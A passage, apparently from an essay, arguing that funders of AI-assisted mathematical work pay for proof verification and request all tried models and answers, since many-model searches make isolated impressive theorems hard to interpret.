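Reading the proofs would then be the slowest step. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects that people will eventually understand the new proofs, fix them where necessary and write better versions, but says that each of these will take time. In *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, mathematicians protesting an AI contest at Caltech complain that such efforts leave others to do the verification without pay or credit. A funder that pays for 260 answers should also pay someone to read them.

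Trying many models also makes a published theorem harder to interpret. If a useless model has a 5% chance of yielding an impressive theorem, a group that tries 60 independent useless models has about a 95% chance of getting at least one impressive theorem. A funder who sees only that theorem can't tell whether the group did this or chose the right model at the start.

The funder can avoid much of this problem by asking for the full list of models and answers, including the discarded ones. A conflict between two conditions that appears in nine out of ten models is less likely to come from one convenient assumption. But if the agent has stable preferences about the future in all ten models, then experiments are still needed to find out whether a trained language model has such preferences, even if the results are unanimous.
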